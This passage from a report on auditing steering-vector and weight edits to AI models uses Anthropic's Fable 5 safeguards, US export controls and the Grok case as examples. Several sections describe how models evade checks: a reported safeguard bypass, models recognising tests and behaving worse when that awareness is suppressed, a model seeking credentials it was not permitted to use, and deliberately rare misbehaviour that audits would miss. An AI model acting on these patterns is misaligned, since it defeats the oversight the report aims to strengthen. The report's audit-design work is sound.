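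Customers can also fine-tune some commercial models through the provider's own service. The provider holds the weights, so it can reapply the fix and test the model before the customer uses it. But it may not know which behaviors matter for the customer's product. If the screening company bought its model from a large developer and fine-tuned it on its own hiring records, the developer's tests might never include paired résumés, so the company would need to run that test itself on the fine-tuned model.

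A provider that releases a model's weights publicly cannot control later training or recall downloaded copies. Some users will weaken an edit by accident while teaching the model a new task. Others will try to remove it, and Glass and colleagues note that targeted fine-tuning easily removes safeguards from models with public weights. The provider can test an edit against common kinds of fine-tuning, publish the results and ask users to test again after their own training, but it cannot promise that the behavior will stay fixed in copies that others have retrained.

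## Edits and fixes in deployed systems

The public knows little about which edits providers use in their commercial systems. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but has more safeguards. Its system card, a document on the model's tests and safeguards, originally said that Anthropic would limit the model's help with frontier AI development, such as designing specialized chips. Willison (2026) preserved the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier AI development, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell the user. By contrast, the service openly passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model.

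The card said Anthropic would do this through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA, trains a small set of weights. The wording shows that a leading developer considered steering suitable for a commercial product, but not that a steering vector ever changed a customer's answer. The passage also didn't specify the layers, directions or strengths, or how much worse the answers would be. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

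Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage". By June 10, Anthropic had apologized and said it would make the limits visible. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the replacement on June 11. A classifier now detects these requests. Anthropic's apps send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Software developers who use the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

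*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and wrongly affect fewer requests. This argument has some merit, since Anthropic warned that the visible version might flag more harmless requests. But it also implies that the hidden version worked partly because users didn't know about it. A regulator could not treat such an edit as robust, because it might become less effective as soon as someone described it in public.

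The revised card keeps one piece of evidence about side effects. It says the original safeguards involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without the safeguards. That comparison does not cover accuracy or resistance to jailbreaks, and the card does not say which of the three methods caused the failures.

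### Why disclosure mattered

Outsiders learned of the hidden limits only because Anthropic reported them. General testing would have been very unlikely to find the limits, because they affected only 3 requests in 10,000. If they cut the model's success rate on those requests from 80 to 60 percent, the average over all traffic would fall by 0.006 percentage points, which no ordinary benchmark could detect.

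A tester who knew which subject to examine would have a much easier job. Sending about 80 relevant requests to the limited model and 80 to an unlimited copy would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 60 percent. But ordinary customers had no unlimited copy, so they could not easily tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

Visible safeguards make measurement easier but not automatic. The system card reports that on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding tasks, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88 percent for Mythos 5. Outside evaluators had to do more work to separate Fable 5's answers from Opus 4.8's. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. An evaluator who overlooked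 the logs would have credited Fable 5 with work done by Opus 4.8.

The episode also gives other developers a reason not to disclose their edits. Anthropic drew heavy criticism for a policy it had disclosed, while a company that made a similar edit without mentioning it would probably have drawn none. A legal duty to report edits would reduce the advantage of staying silent. Developers could submit these reports to the regulator confidentially, as they do with Model Reports under the EU's Code of Practice. Confidentiality would also address Anthropic's concern about users probing its safeguards.

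A regulator would still need a way to check the report. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of the card's main results depend on internal test systems or configurations that outsiders cannot use. It adds that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and test questions that had leaked into training data.

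A regulator should also keep dated copies of what providers publish. Anthropic's revised description of the safeguard no longer mentions steering vectors, and the June 11 update deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version. The original wording survives in quotations by Willison and in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

### The June 2026 export controls

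On June 12, three days after the release, a dispute over Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards led the US government to restrict both models. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to them. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited a risk that the models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

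The US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government's order to suspend access gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, but a dispute over a new bypass still arose within days.

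Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It reported that several less capable models could produce the same results, and argued that a narrow flaw did not justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. The department disagreed about the risk but has published little of its reasoning.

| Date | Commerce Department's decision | Reasons made public |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License required for foreign nationals' access to both models | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
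| June 26 | Named partners may use Mythos 5 without a license | "Appropriate safeguards" and progress in talks |
| June 30 | All of these controls withdrawn | A new evaluation of diversion risk, and commitments by Anthropic |

The June 26 decision covered the model with fewer safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's finding that the safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. The approval therefore depended at least partly on who would use the model.

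### What Anthropic changed and who tested it

Anthropic addressed the problem with a new safety classifier rather than an activation-level edit. It trained the classifier to recognize the reported behavior, block the request and pass it to Opus 4.8. Of the remedies compared in the first section, this is closest to an output filter, although the classifier can also act on the request before the model answers. Anthropic's account describes no change to Fable 5's weights or activations.

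Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. This is evidence that the classifier affects behavior, which is more useful to a regulator than a statement that it is running. But the figure covers only one technique, and Anthropic does not give the number of attempts. A tester would need about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the block rate exceeds 99 percent. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

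Anthropic also disclosed that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how many more. A regulator would need that figure to compare the classifier with another remedy.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, did the outside testing. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong too, its opinion does not explain why the department restricted the model on June 12 and released it on June 30.

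CAISI's own results might explain the change, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of them. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations. Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume on the day the controls ended (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the June 12 order was based on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026).

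### What officials accepted

Lutnick's June 30 letter, which Reuters saw and The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes, lists what Anthropic agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks associated with the models
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity

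None of the quoted commitments sets a maximum failure rate, specifies a test or requires Anthropic to keep the new classifier. They cover the company's conduct rather than its model's behavior. This leaves room to respond to new attacks but makes it hard to tell later whether the fix has failed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted at the time that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

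In a letter of August 3, 2026, five U.S. senators asked the administration how it decides to impose, narrow or lift restrictions, and how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability or an unacceptable capability. They also asked what process affected companies have for proposing a remedy or appealing.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Such a scale could help a regulator decide how urgently to act. The regulator would still need to test the repaired system to find out whether the fix works.

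The case also weakens the argument that regulators need activation-level edits for speed. Anthropic trained a new classifier and returned Fable 5 to service on July 1, 19 days after the order, without retraining the model. A provider that offers an edit as an emergency measure should therefore explain why a filter would not work, and sometimes it could. Blocking a request is a reasonable response to a suspected cyberattack, but a hiring tool has to assess every applicant, so the screening company cannot correct racial bias by blocking résumés.

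Deployed safeguards also keep changing after officials have approved a model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update on August 7 that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The update was meant to stop blocking harmless questions, and it changed different safeguards from those at issue in June. But test results from June would no longer describe how Fable 5 handled biology in August, even if its weights had stayed the same. Inspection results would likewise be out of date if a provider later adjusted the strength or direction of a run-time edit.

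### The Grok investigation

The European Commission is investigating the social network X over the sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok that led to the EU's nudification ban. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok alter photos of real people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The investigation was still unresolved in early December 2026.

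X falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so its duties extend beyond the image model. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls as managed. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

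Vergnolle criticizes the safeguards X had when the images spread. The article does not describe any remedy that X has since offered the Commission, so it does not show whether X has fixed the problem or whether any fix involved changing Grok's activations.

The legal standard is clearer. In a separate case about scam advertisements, the European Commission examined first whether Meta had properly assessed the risk, and then whether its measures were "proportionate, reasonable, and effective" (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It criticized Meta for overlooking tactics that scammers used repeatedly, and for learning too little from a risk that had stayed largely the same over four annual reports. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

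Under the same approach, an activation-level edit to Grok would be at most part of an answer. X would first have to assess how people use Grok to make illegal images, including through the kind of indirect prompts that brought back erased concepts in the image-generator tests. It would then need evidence that fewer such images appear. Even a successful edit would not remove images already on the platform or stop users from posting images made with other tools, so X would need measures for those risks as well.

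In July 2026, the Commission approved corrective measures that X had proposed after a €120 million fine in a separate DSA case that did not involve Grok, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The decision shows that X can resolve a dispute by offering such measures, but it does not show how much proof the Commission would want for a change inside an AI model.

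### The gap in regulatory precedent

None of these cases sets a precedent for accepting or rejecting an activation-level edit as a remedy. Anthropic chose Fable 5's hidden limits itself and withdrew them under public criticism, without an order from a regulator. The Commerce Department lifted its controls after Anthropic added a classifier. The Grok investigation has not produced a decision on any remedy.

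A lawsuit over the export controls is also unlikely to settle what evidence would prove that a model had been repaired. Mayer Brown reports that Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5, asked a court to block the June 12 order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its legal authority. A court could rule on that argument without considering such evidence or whether Anthropic's safeguards worked.

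A precedent could still exist outside these cases without the public knowing. At the House hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. The senators' August letter also asked about any "stipulated modifications" to AI models that officials had communicated to developers, formally or informally, and how officials recorded them. The question does not establish that officials had demanded such changes, but if they had asked a developer to alter a model's activations, they might have discussed the request and the evidence they accepted only in private letters or conversations.

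## How an auditor could verify an edit

An auditor has no public precedent to follow and would have to build a procedure from research practice. The table lists the steps in order. An outsider can do some of them by sending the model ordinary queries, but finding out why an edit works requires the provider's cooperation.

| Step | Access needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim in writing | The provider's documents | Which results would count as failure |
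| Confirm the edit on every serving route and model version | Model files for an embedded edit; the serving system for a run-time edit | Whether customers get the edited model |
| Rebuild the direction | The stated data, the code and the model's activations | Whether the provider described the edit correctly |
| Compare with the unedited model, a control edit and a plain prompt | A way to switch the edit off and replace it | Whether the chosen direction causes the change, and whether a simpler remedy would do as well |
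| Test on inputs the provider has not seen | Ordinary queries | How often the edited model fails on inputs of that kind |
| Look for side effects | Queries to the edited and unedited models | Changes in other behavior |
| Retest after fine-tuning or compression | The weights, or the provider's fine-tuning service | Whether the effect survives the changes tried |
| Monitor in use | Records of real decisions | Failures that earlier tests missed |

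### From the written claim to the running model

The provider states its claim first because a provider that picks its measure after seeing the results can pick a favorable one. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) notes that switching between two common ways of scoring a model's output can change which of the model's components seem to matter.

The screening company might commit to keeping the gap in interview rates between Black and White versions of the same résumé below 1 percentage point for IT and nursing jobs, with the prompts its customers use. It would also commit to keeping the overall interview rate within 3 points of the unedited model's, and both limits would have to hold after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 applications. The company would also list the edit's layers, token positions, directions and neutral values, and give a hash of the model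 file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if anyone alters even one number in it.

The auditor then checks that customers get this model. For an embedded edit, the auditor compares the hash on each server with this model's hash and multiplies dᵀ by the edited matrices. For a run-time edit, the auditor records activations while the system handles requests. After a shift to the midpoint, the component along d should equal the stated neutral value (6.7 in the two-dimensional example) at every edited point.

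A product may handle requests through several routes, such as a website, a programming interface and a backup model for busy periods. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes about 720 simulated investigations run with the model's safety classifiers switched on. Some blocked requests went to older models, so the combined system scored slightly worse on several measures of behavior. If the screening company sends long applications to a cheaper model, that model needs the edit and the tests too.

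An auditor can also submit résumés through an ordinary customer account and compare the decisions with those of the audited copy, in case the provider turns the edit on only for official queries. Suppose the edited and unedited models disagree on 10 percent of résumés, and each always gives the same answer to the same résumé. If customers were getting the unedited model, the chance that 50 random résumés would all receive the same decisions as in the audited copy would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

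### Finding out why the behavior changed

To rebuild the direction, the auditor runs the provider's examples through the model, subtracts one group's mean activation from the other's, and compares the result with the provider's vector. Because the data are the same, the cosine similarity should be very close to 1. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions almost always have a similarity between −0.05 and 0.05, so 0.3 would be far above chance, but the two directions would still be 73 degrees apart. Repeating the calculation on two separate halves of the data shows whether the direction depends on a few unusual examples.

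A close match confirms the provider's account of how it made the edit. It provides little evidence about the model's behavior, so the comparison is the easiest step to drop if time is short.

Comparing the edited model with other versions is more valuable. Suppose the unedited model has a gap of 8 points and the edited model has a gap of 1. A control edit of the same size in a random direction leaves a gap of 7, and a plain anti-bias prompt on the unedited model leaves a gap of 5. The choice of direction explains most of the improvement, and the edit reduces the gap by 4 points more than the prompt does. If the control had also reduced the gap to 1, almost any disturbance of that size would have worked. A regulator might still welcome the smaller gap, but would have less reason to expect it on new inputs.

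The auditor also has to test the edit at the strength customers will get. Anthropic's experiments on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners in April 2026, show why. In one case, the model had searched for login credentials it was not supposed to use, and researchers steered a feature associated with unsafe code. Weakening the feature made the model stop searching and do the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening it also reduced the searching, but only because the model refused more often. In some other cases, moderate strengthening made the bad behavior more common, and only stronger steering reduced it. Results at one strength therefore don't reliably predict results at another, and two edits that produce the same score may work in different ways.

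### How many tests are enough

The next tests should use inputs that the provider has not seen, such as résumés from other occupations, customers' own prompts and indirect signs of race. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of such inputs. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

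upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

With no failures in 300 trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent. A single failure in those 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1 percent.

The trials have to be independent. If an auditor makes 300 tests by putting each of 30 résumés into ten prompts, and the outcome depends only on the résumé, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5 percent. The bound also covers only inputs like those tested.

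A regulator could set the required bound by dividing the number of failures it would tolerate in a year by the number of relevant cases. The figures in this table are invented.

| Use | Relevant cases a year | Failures tolerated a year | Required bound | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant that should avoid slang | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 59 |
| Customer-service model that should not promise refunds | 20,000 | 200 | 1% | 299 |
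| Triage model that should flag emergencies | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Chatbot that should refuse to help build weapons | 100,000 | 1 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

Human testers could not write the 300,000 requests needed for the last row. A program could generate them, but many would be near copies of each other. The provider would probably need a second safeguard. If an edit fails 0.1 percent of the time and a filter fails 1 percent of the time, the combined failure rate is 0.001 percent. This assumes that the filter does no worse on requests that defeat the edit, but a well-disguised request could defeat both.

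Attackers search for prompts that get past a safeguard, and someone who finds one can use it a thousand times. To assess the risk of misuse, a regulator therefore needs to know how long skilled people tried to break the safeguard and what they found, as well as the failure rate on a fixed set of requests.

The hiring claim needs a different calculation because it concerns a gap between two groups. If the model answers differently for the two résumés in 9 percent of pairs, the margin of error for n pairs is about 1.96 × √(0.09/n). Reducing it to 1 percentage point takes about 3,500 pairs, each based on a different résumé. With that many pairs, the test would support the company's claim only if the measured gap were almost exactly zero. If the measured gap were half a point, the auditor would need about 14,000 pairs to show that the true gap was below 1 point.

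Requiring zero failures can also reject good edits. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. The regulator could allow a few failures in a larger test, or let the provider try again. But with unlimited retries, a bad edit could eventually pass by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing a single 300-trial test, and about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

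Very rare failures will get past most audits. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 requests, 3,000 trials have a 26 percent chance of catching it, while a million customer requests would produce about 100 cases. A model could in theory exploit this difference by deliberately misbehaving very rarely. Anthropic tested whether its models could do so by asking them to take a harmless action 1 percent of the time. When the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a working method, Claude Mythos 5.1 took the action less than 1 percent of the time, which would make such behavior even harder to detect. When it had to find its own method, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts.

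### When a model registers that it is being tested

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false if the model can tell the two apart. Test awareness refers to signs, in a model's text or activations, that it has identified its input as a test.

Anthropic measured test awareness in Mythos Preview with an activation verbalizer, a tool that translates activations into sentences. The company applied the tool to simulated conversations from its automated safety audit, excluding those that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Signs of test awareness appeared in 7.6 percent of the model's turns, and ambiguous signs appeared in another 9.4 percent. Most of the awareness did not appear in the model's text, so someone reading the transcripts would have missed it. In transcripts of real coding work inside the company, signs appeared in only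 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 percent.

Part of the difference may come from subject matter, since the audit covered far stranger situations than ordinary coding. Anthropic notes that high-stakes real situations might also lead the model to wrongly suspect a test more often. Still, the comparison suggests that the model often had information that could distinguish tests from real use.

Anthropic later compared three measures of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5: translating activations into text, using probes, and asking the model afterward how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, but they agreed only weakly, so a regulator should be wary of any single figure for test awareness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports more written test awareness than in earlier models, with only modest effects on behavior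 so far.

To find out whether test awareness affects behavior, Anthropic subtracted steering vectors associated with it and repeated its audits. It built three vectors by taking prompts about testing, monitoring, or behaving differently when observed, and contrasting them with similar prompts that lacked those features. It built the control vectors from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

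| | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering strength, relative to the average activation length at the middle layer | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Effect on misaligned behavior | Moderate increase | Clear increase with one vector; smaller or inconsistent effects with the other two |
| Where the increase was largest | Cooperation with misuse | Accepting claims of authorization that the model could not verify, and bypassing approval steps |
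| Effect of the control vectors | Smaller or not significant | Comparable to the clearest vector, or smaller |

The first result is fairly good evidence that ordinary tests made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it was. Even with the signal suppressed, though, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering. The evidence for Mythos 5 is weaker, because some irrelevant vectors increased misaligned behavior about as much as the clearest test-awareness vector did. The 200 scenarios also came from a selection with unusually high test awareness.

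Test awareness can also distort results in the other direction. Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model complied with a request even though its activations suggested it had treated the scenario as a fake test of whether it would refuse. An auditor would count these as failures, although the model might have refused a real request.

More realistic tests help, but they may not be enough. In the Mythos 5 study, scenarios based on real coding sessions produced the least test awareness. Their probe readings resembled those from actual use, but the other two methods still found a marked difference. The screening company has an advantage because it can test on real applications. Its auditor could take one application the tool has already handled, change the name, and resubmit it through the same system, where little about it would suggest a test.

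### Whether a steered model is still the certified model

A certificate should apply to one specific combination of weights, edit, edit strength, standing instructions and serving software. An auditor who suppresses the model's awareness of being tested adds another edit, so the answers come from a model that no customer will use.

The best argument for steering the model during a test is that the auditor has few other ways to estimate how much better the model looks in the test than it is. The main objection is that steering may change other behavior too. Anthropic warns that one of its three vectors may also make the model friendlier and more conversational, and that alone could lead it to help with harmful requests. The auditor's vector may also overlap with the provider's edit, in which case steering could weaken the fix being tested.

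People can also disagree about what a change means. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi covers two readings of a similar experiment on an earlier Claude model. Suppressing test awareness may have shown how the model would respond to real misuse. Or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. In that case, the model would also ask this with real users, and the steering disabled a working defense. Thezvi adds that it should not be very hard to test which reading is right.

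An auditor could certify only the results from the configuration that customers get, and use the steered runs to check for possible problems. If suppressing test awareness raises the failure rate much more than several control vectors do, the auditor should gather more evidence from real inputs before deciding. If suppressing it makes no difference, that is only mildly reassuring, because the vector may have missed the relevant signal.

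### Side effects, retesting and monitoring

To check for side effects, the auditor can start with the automated comparison that Pope and colleagues developed, then test jailbreak resistance and behaviors close to the one the provider edited. These tests should use the same configuration as the main tests.

After fine-tuning, an auditor should run the behavioral tests again, since refusals returned in Glass and colleagues' trial while the edit stayed almost intact. The edit may also need a new direction, because one that reduced a problem before training may do something else afterward. When Anthropic studied how later training had changed Mythos Preview, it found that individual features often came to have different effects on behavior.

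Compression can disturb an embedded edit because it rounds the weights. In the two-dimensional example, the first column of the edited matrix is (−0.32, 0.24), and its dot product with d is 0. Rounding to one decimal place changes the column to (−0.3, 0.2) and the dot product to −0.02. An inspector has to allow for some rounding error, so the decision should depend on whether the compressed model still passes the behavioral tests.

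Once the tool is in use, the company could resubmit 500 real applications a month with changed names and ignore the second answer when deciding each application. If the two answers differ for 9 percent of applications, the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points for one month's results, which is small enough to detect a large relapse, and about 0.8 points for a year's. These checks would also reveal problems that begin when a customer rewrites its prompt, which testing before release cannot catch. This kind of monitoring is harder for rare and dangerous requests, because nobody can tell from ordinary records how many the system failed to notice.

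### Shared standards for interpretability research

Two auditors who followed these steps could still disagree about what counts as a fair control or a close enough match. Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability needs common auditing standards. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behavior in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. A regulator who had read only one of the first two papers could have been confident in a wrong conclusion.

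One proposal is an online platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work, and can revise their posts at any time. The most useful practices would become written guidelines, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone found a flaw in one experiment, an auditor could find every safety claim that relied on it.

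The paper's early examples of guidelines fit activation-level edits well. Researchers should test on held-out data, run the method on a null baseline such as a random model, report failures as well as successes, and confirm correlations by changing the model. For steering, the paper recommends a diverse set of benchmarks, because effects may weaken on unfamiliar inputs. Other fields have precedents for such guidelines. Biologists agreed on the minimum information a paper must report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once, and medical researchers use a shared system to grade the certainty of evidence.

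These guidelines are too general for a regulator to enforce. The guideline on "diverse benchmarks", for example, doesn't specify how many to use or how much weakening is acceptable. The paper leaves such details to later work and says that no audit system should be trusted until people have tested and refined it in practice. It also warns that passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is. Volunteers on an open platform also cannot replicate experiments on commercial models whose weights they don't have.

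Before a complete standard exists, regulators could start by requiring a short common report that gives the edit's formula, the source data, every strength and layer the provider tried, the controls and the failures. This would make later disagreements easier to settle, even if it could not establish where to set the pass mark.

### Models built to be interpretable

Some researchers think that auditing edits to ordinary models is the wrong goal. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) argues that tools applied after training can explain a model's behavior but cannot change it systematically or at scale. Yang wants models that produce intermediate results, called checkpoints, while they compute an answer. People should be able to understand each checkpoint without a separate tool, and changing one should change the later computation. In Yang's example,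 a customer-service model calculates a refund in several steps, and an auditor or a program can check and correct the amount before the model replies.

Yang considers checkpoints at several stages of a model's computation the minimum. The model's written reasoning is not enough, because it may not reflect the actual computation, and a single checkpoint, as in a concept-bottleneck model, shows only one stage. But requiring every part of the model to be readable would be too strict. Large models store far more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles, and giving each direction a single clear meaning would sacrifice most of that capacity.

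The case against existing tools is overstated. Yang's main evidence that edits fail is the medical triage trial, which used a weak sparse autoencoder and a concept-bottleneck model that could hardly do the task. Karvonen and Marks's edit did change hiring decisions, even on inputs unlike the data used to derive its directions. Yang also wants to inspect each answer before it reaches anyone, but a regulator who only needs to know how often a model fails can learn a lot from behavioral tests, even if nobody understands the model.

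Checkpoints would not remove the need for those tests either. In Yang's design, neural networks that nobody can read still produce the values at each checkpoint. A hiring model could display a readable score for "relevant experience" and still score applicants of one race lower. An auditor would catch this only by comparing scores across matched résumés.

The largest obstacle is that nobody has built a general-purpose model of this type. Yang names three unsolved problems: creating a system of symbols broad enough for a general model, joining it to neural networks without a rigid workflow for each task, and deciding which kinds of knowledge belong in each part. The Cyc project, which began in the 1980s, tried to write down general knowledge by hand but never reached that breadth.

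The idea is more practical for narrow products. Yang accepts that experts can build the symbolic part by hand for a limited subject. The screening company could build a tool that extracts qualifications, compares them with the job's requirements, and then decides whether to recommend an interview. An auditor could change one qualification and check that the recommendation changes as it should. For a new high-risk product, a regulator could reasonably ask why the company did not choose such a design. This would help little with models already in use, whose providers need some way to prove that a correction worked.

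### Who would do the work

The provider knows the model best and already has access to everything, but it gains from a favorable result. A private auditor is more independent but may hesitate to fail a provider it depends on for future business. A government body avoids that conflict but has to compete with AI companies for the few people who can do this work. A sensible division of the work would let the provider run the expensive experiments while an outside auditor chooses the final tests, checks the serving system and repeats a sample of the results.

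Companies will resist handing over weights that are expensive to produce and could be stolen. The auditor can instead work on the company's premises or send the company a program to run. For example, the auditor can check an embedded edit for zeros without the weights leaving the building. The auditor needs proof that the program ran on the right file, which is one reason to record the file's hash at the start. In EU cases, the European Commission's implementing regulation binds outside experts to confidentiality and requires them to maintain security protocols.

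Without the provider's cooperation, outsiders can do much less. For example, Simula's review of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card could show what Anthropic failed to report, but it did not test the models and was not meant to.

The cost of an audit depends more on people than on computing. Submitting 3,500 pairs of résumés takes 7,000 short queries, and a program can count the answers. A triage audit of similar size needs doctors to decide which cases are emergencies, and a misuse audit needs specialists to judge whether an answer would help an attacker. A regulator could reduce the burden on small companies by paying for shared test sets and dropping steps that add little in low-risk cases. For instance, the screening company's auditor could skip rebuilding the direction but would still need to run the tests on real applications.

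Providers will tune their edits to any test they know. A company that tries 50 combinations of layers and strengths on a public set of résumés will tend to pick one that happens to suit those résumés. The auditor can therefore keep some tests secret and choose among them only after the provider has submitted the hash of its final model. Once the provider learns which cases it failed, those cases belong in the public set, and the auditor needs new secret ones for the next attempt.
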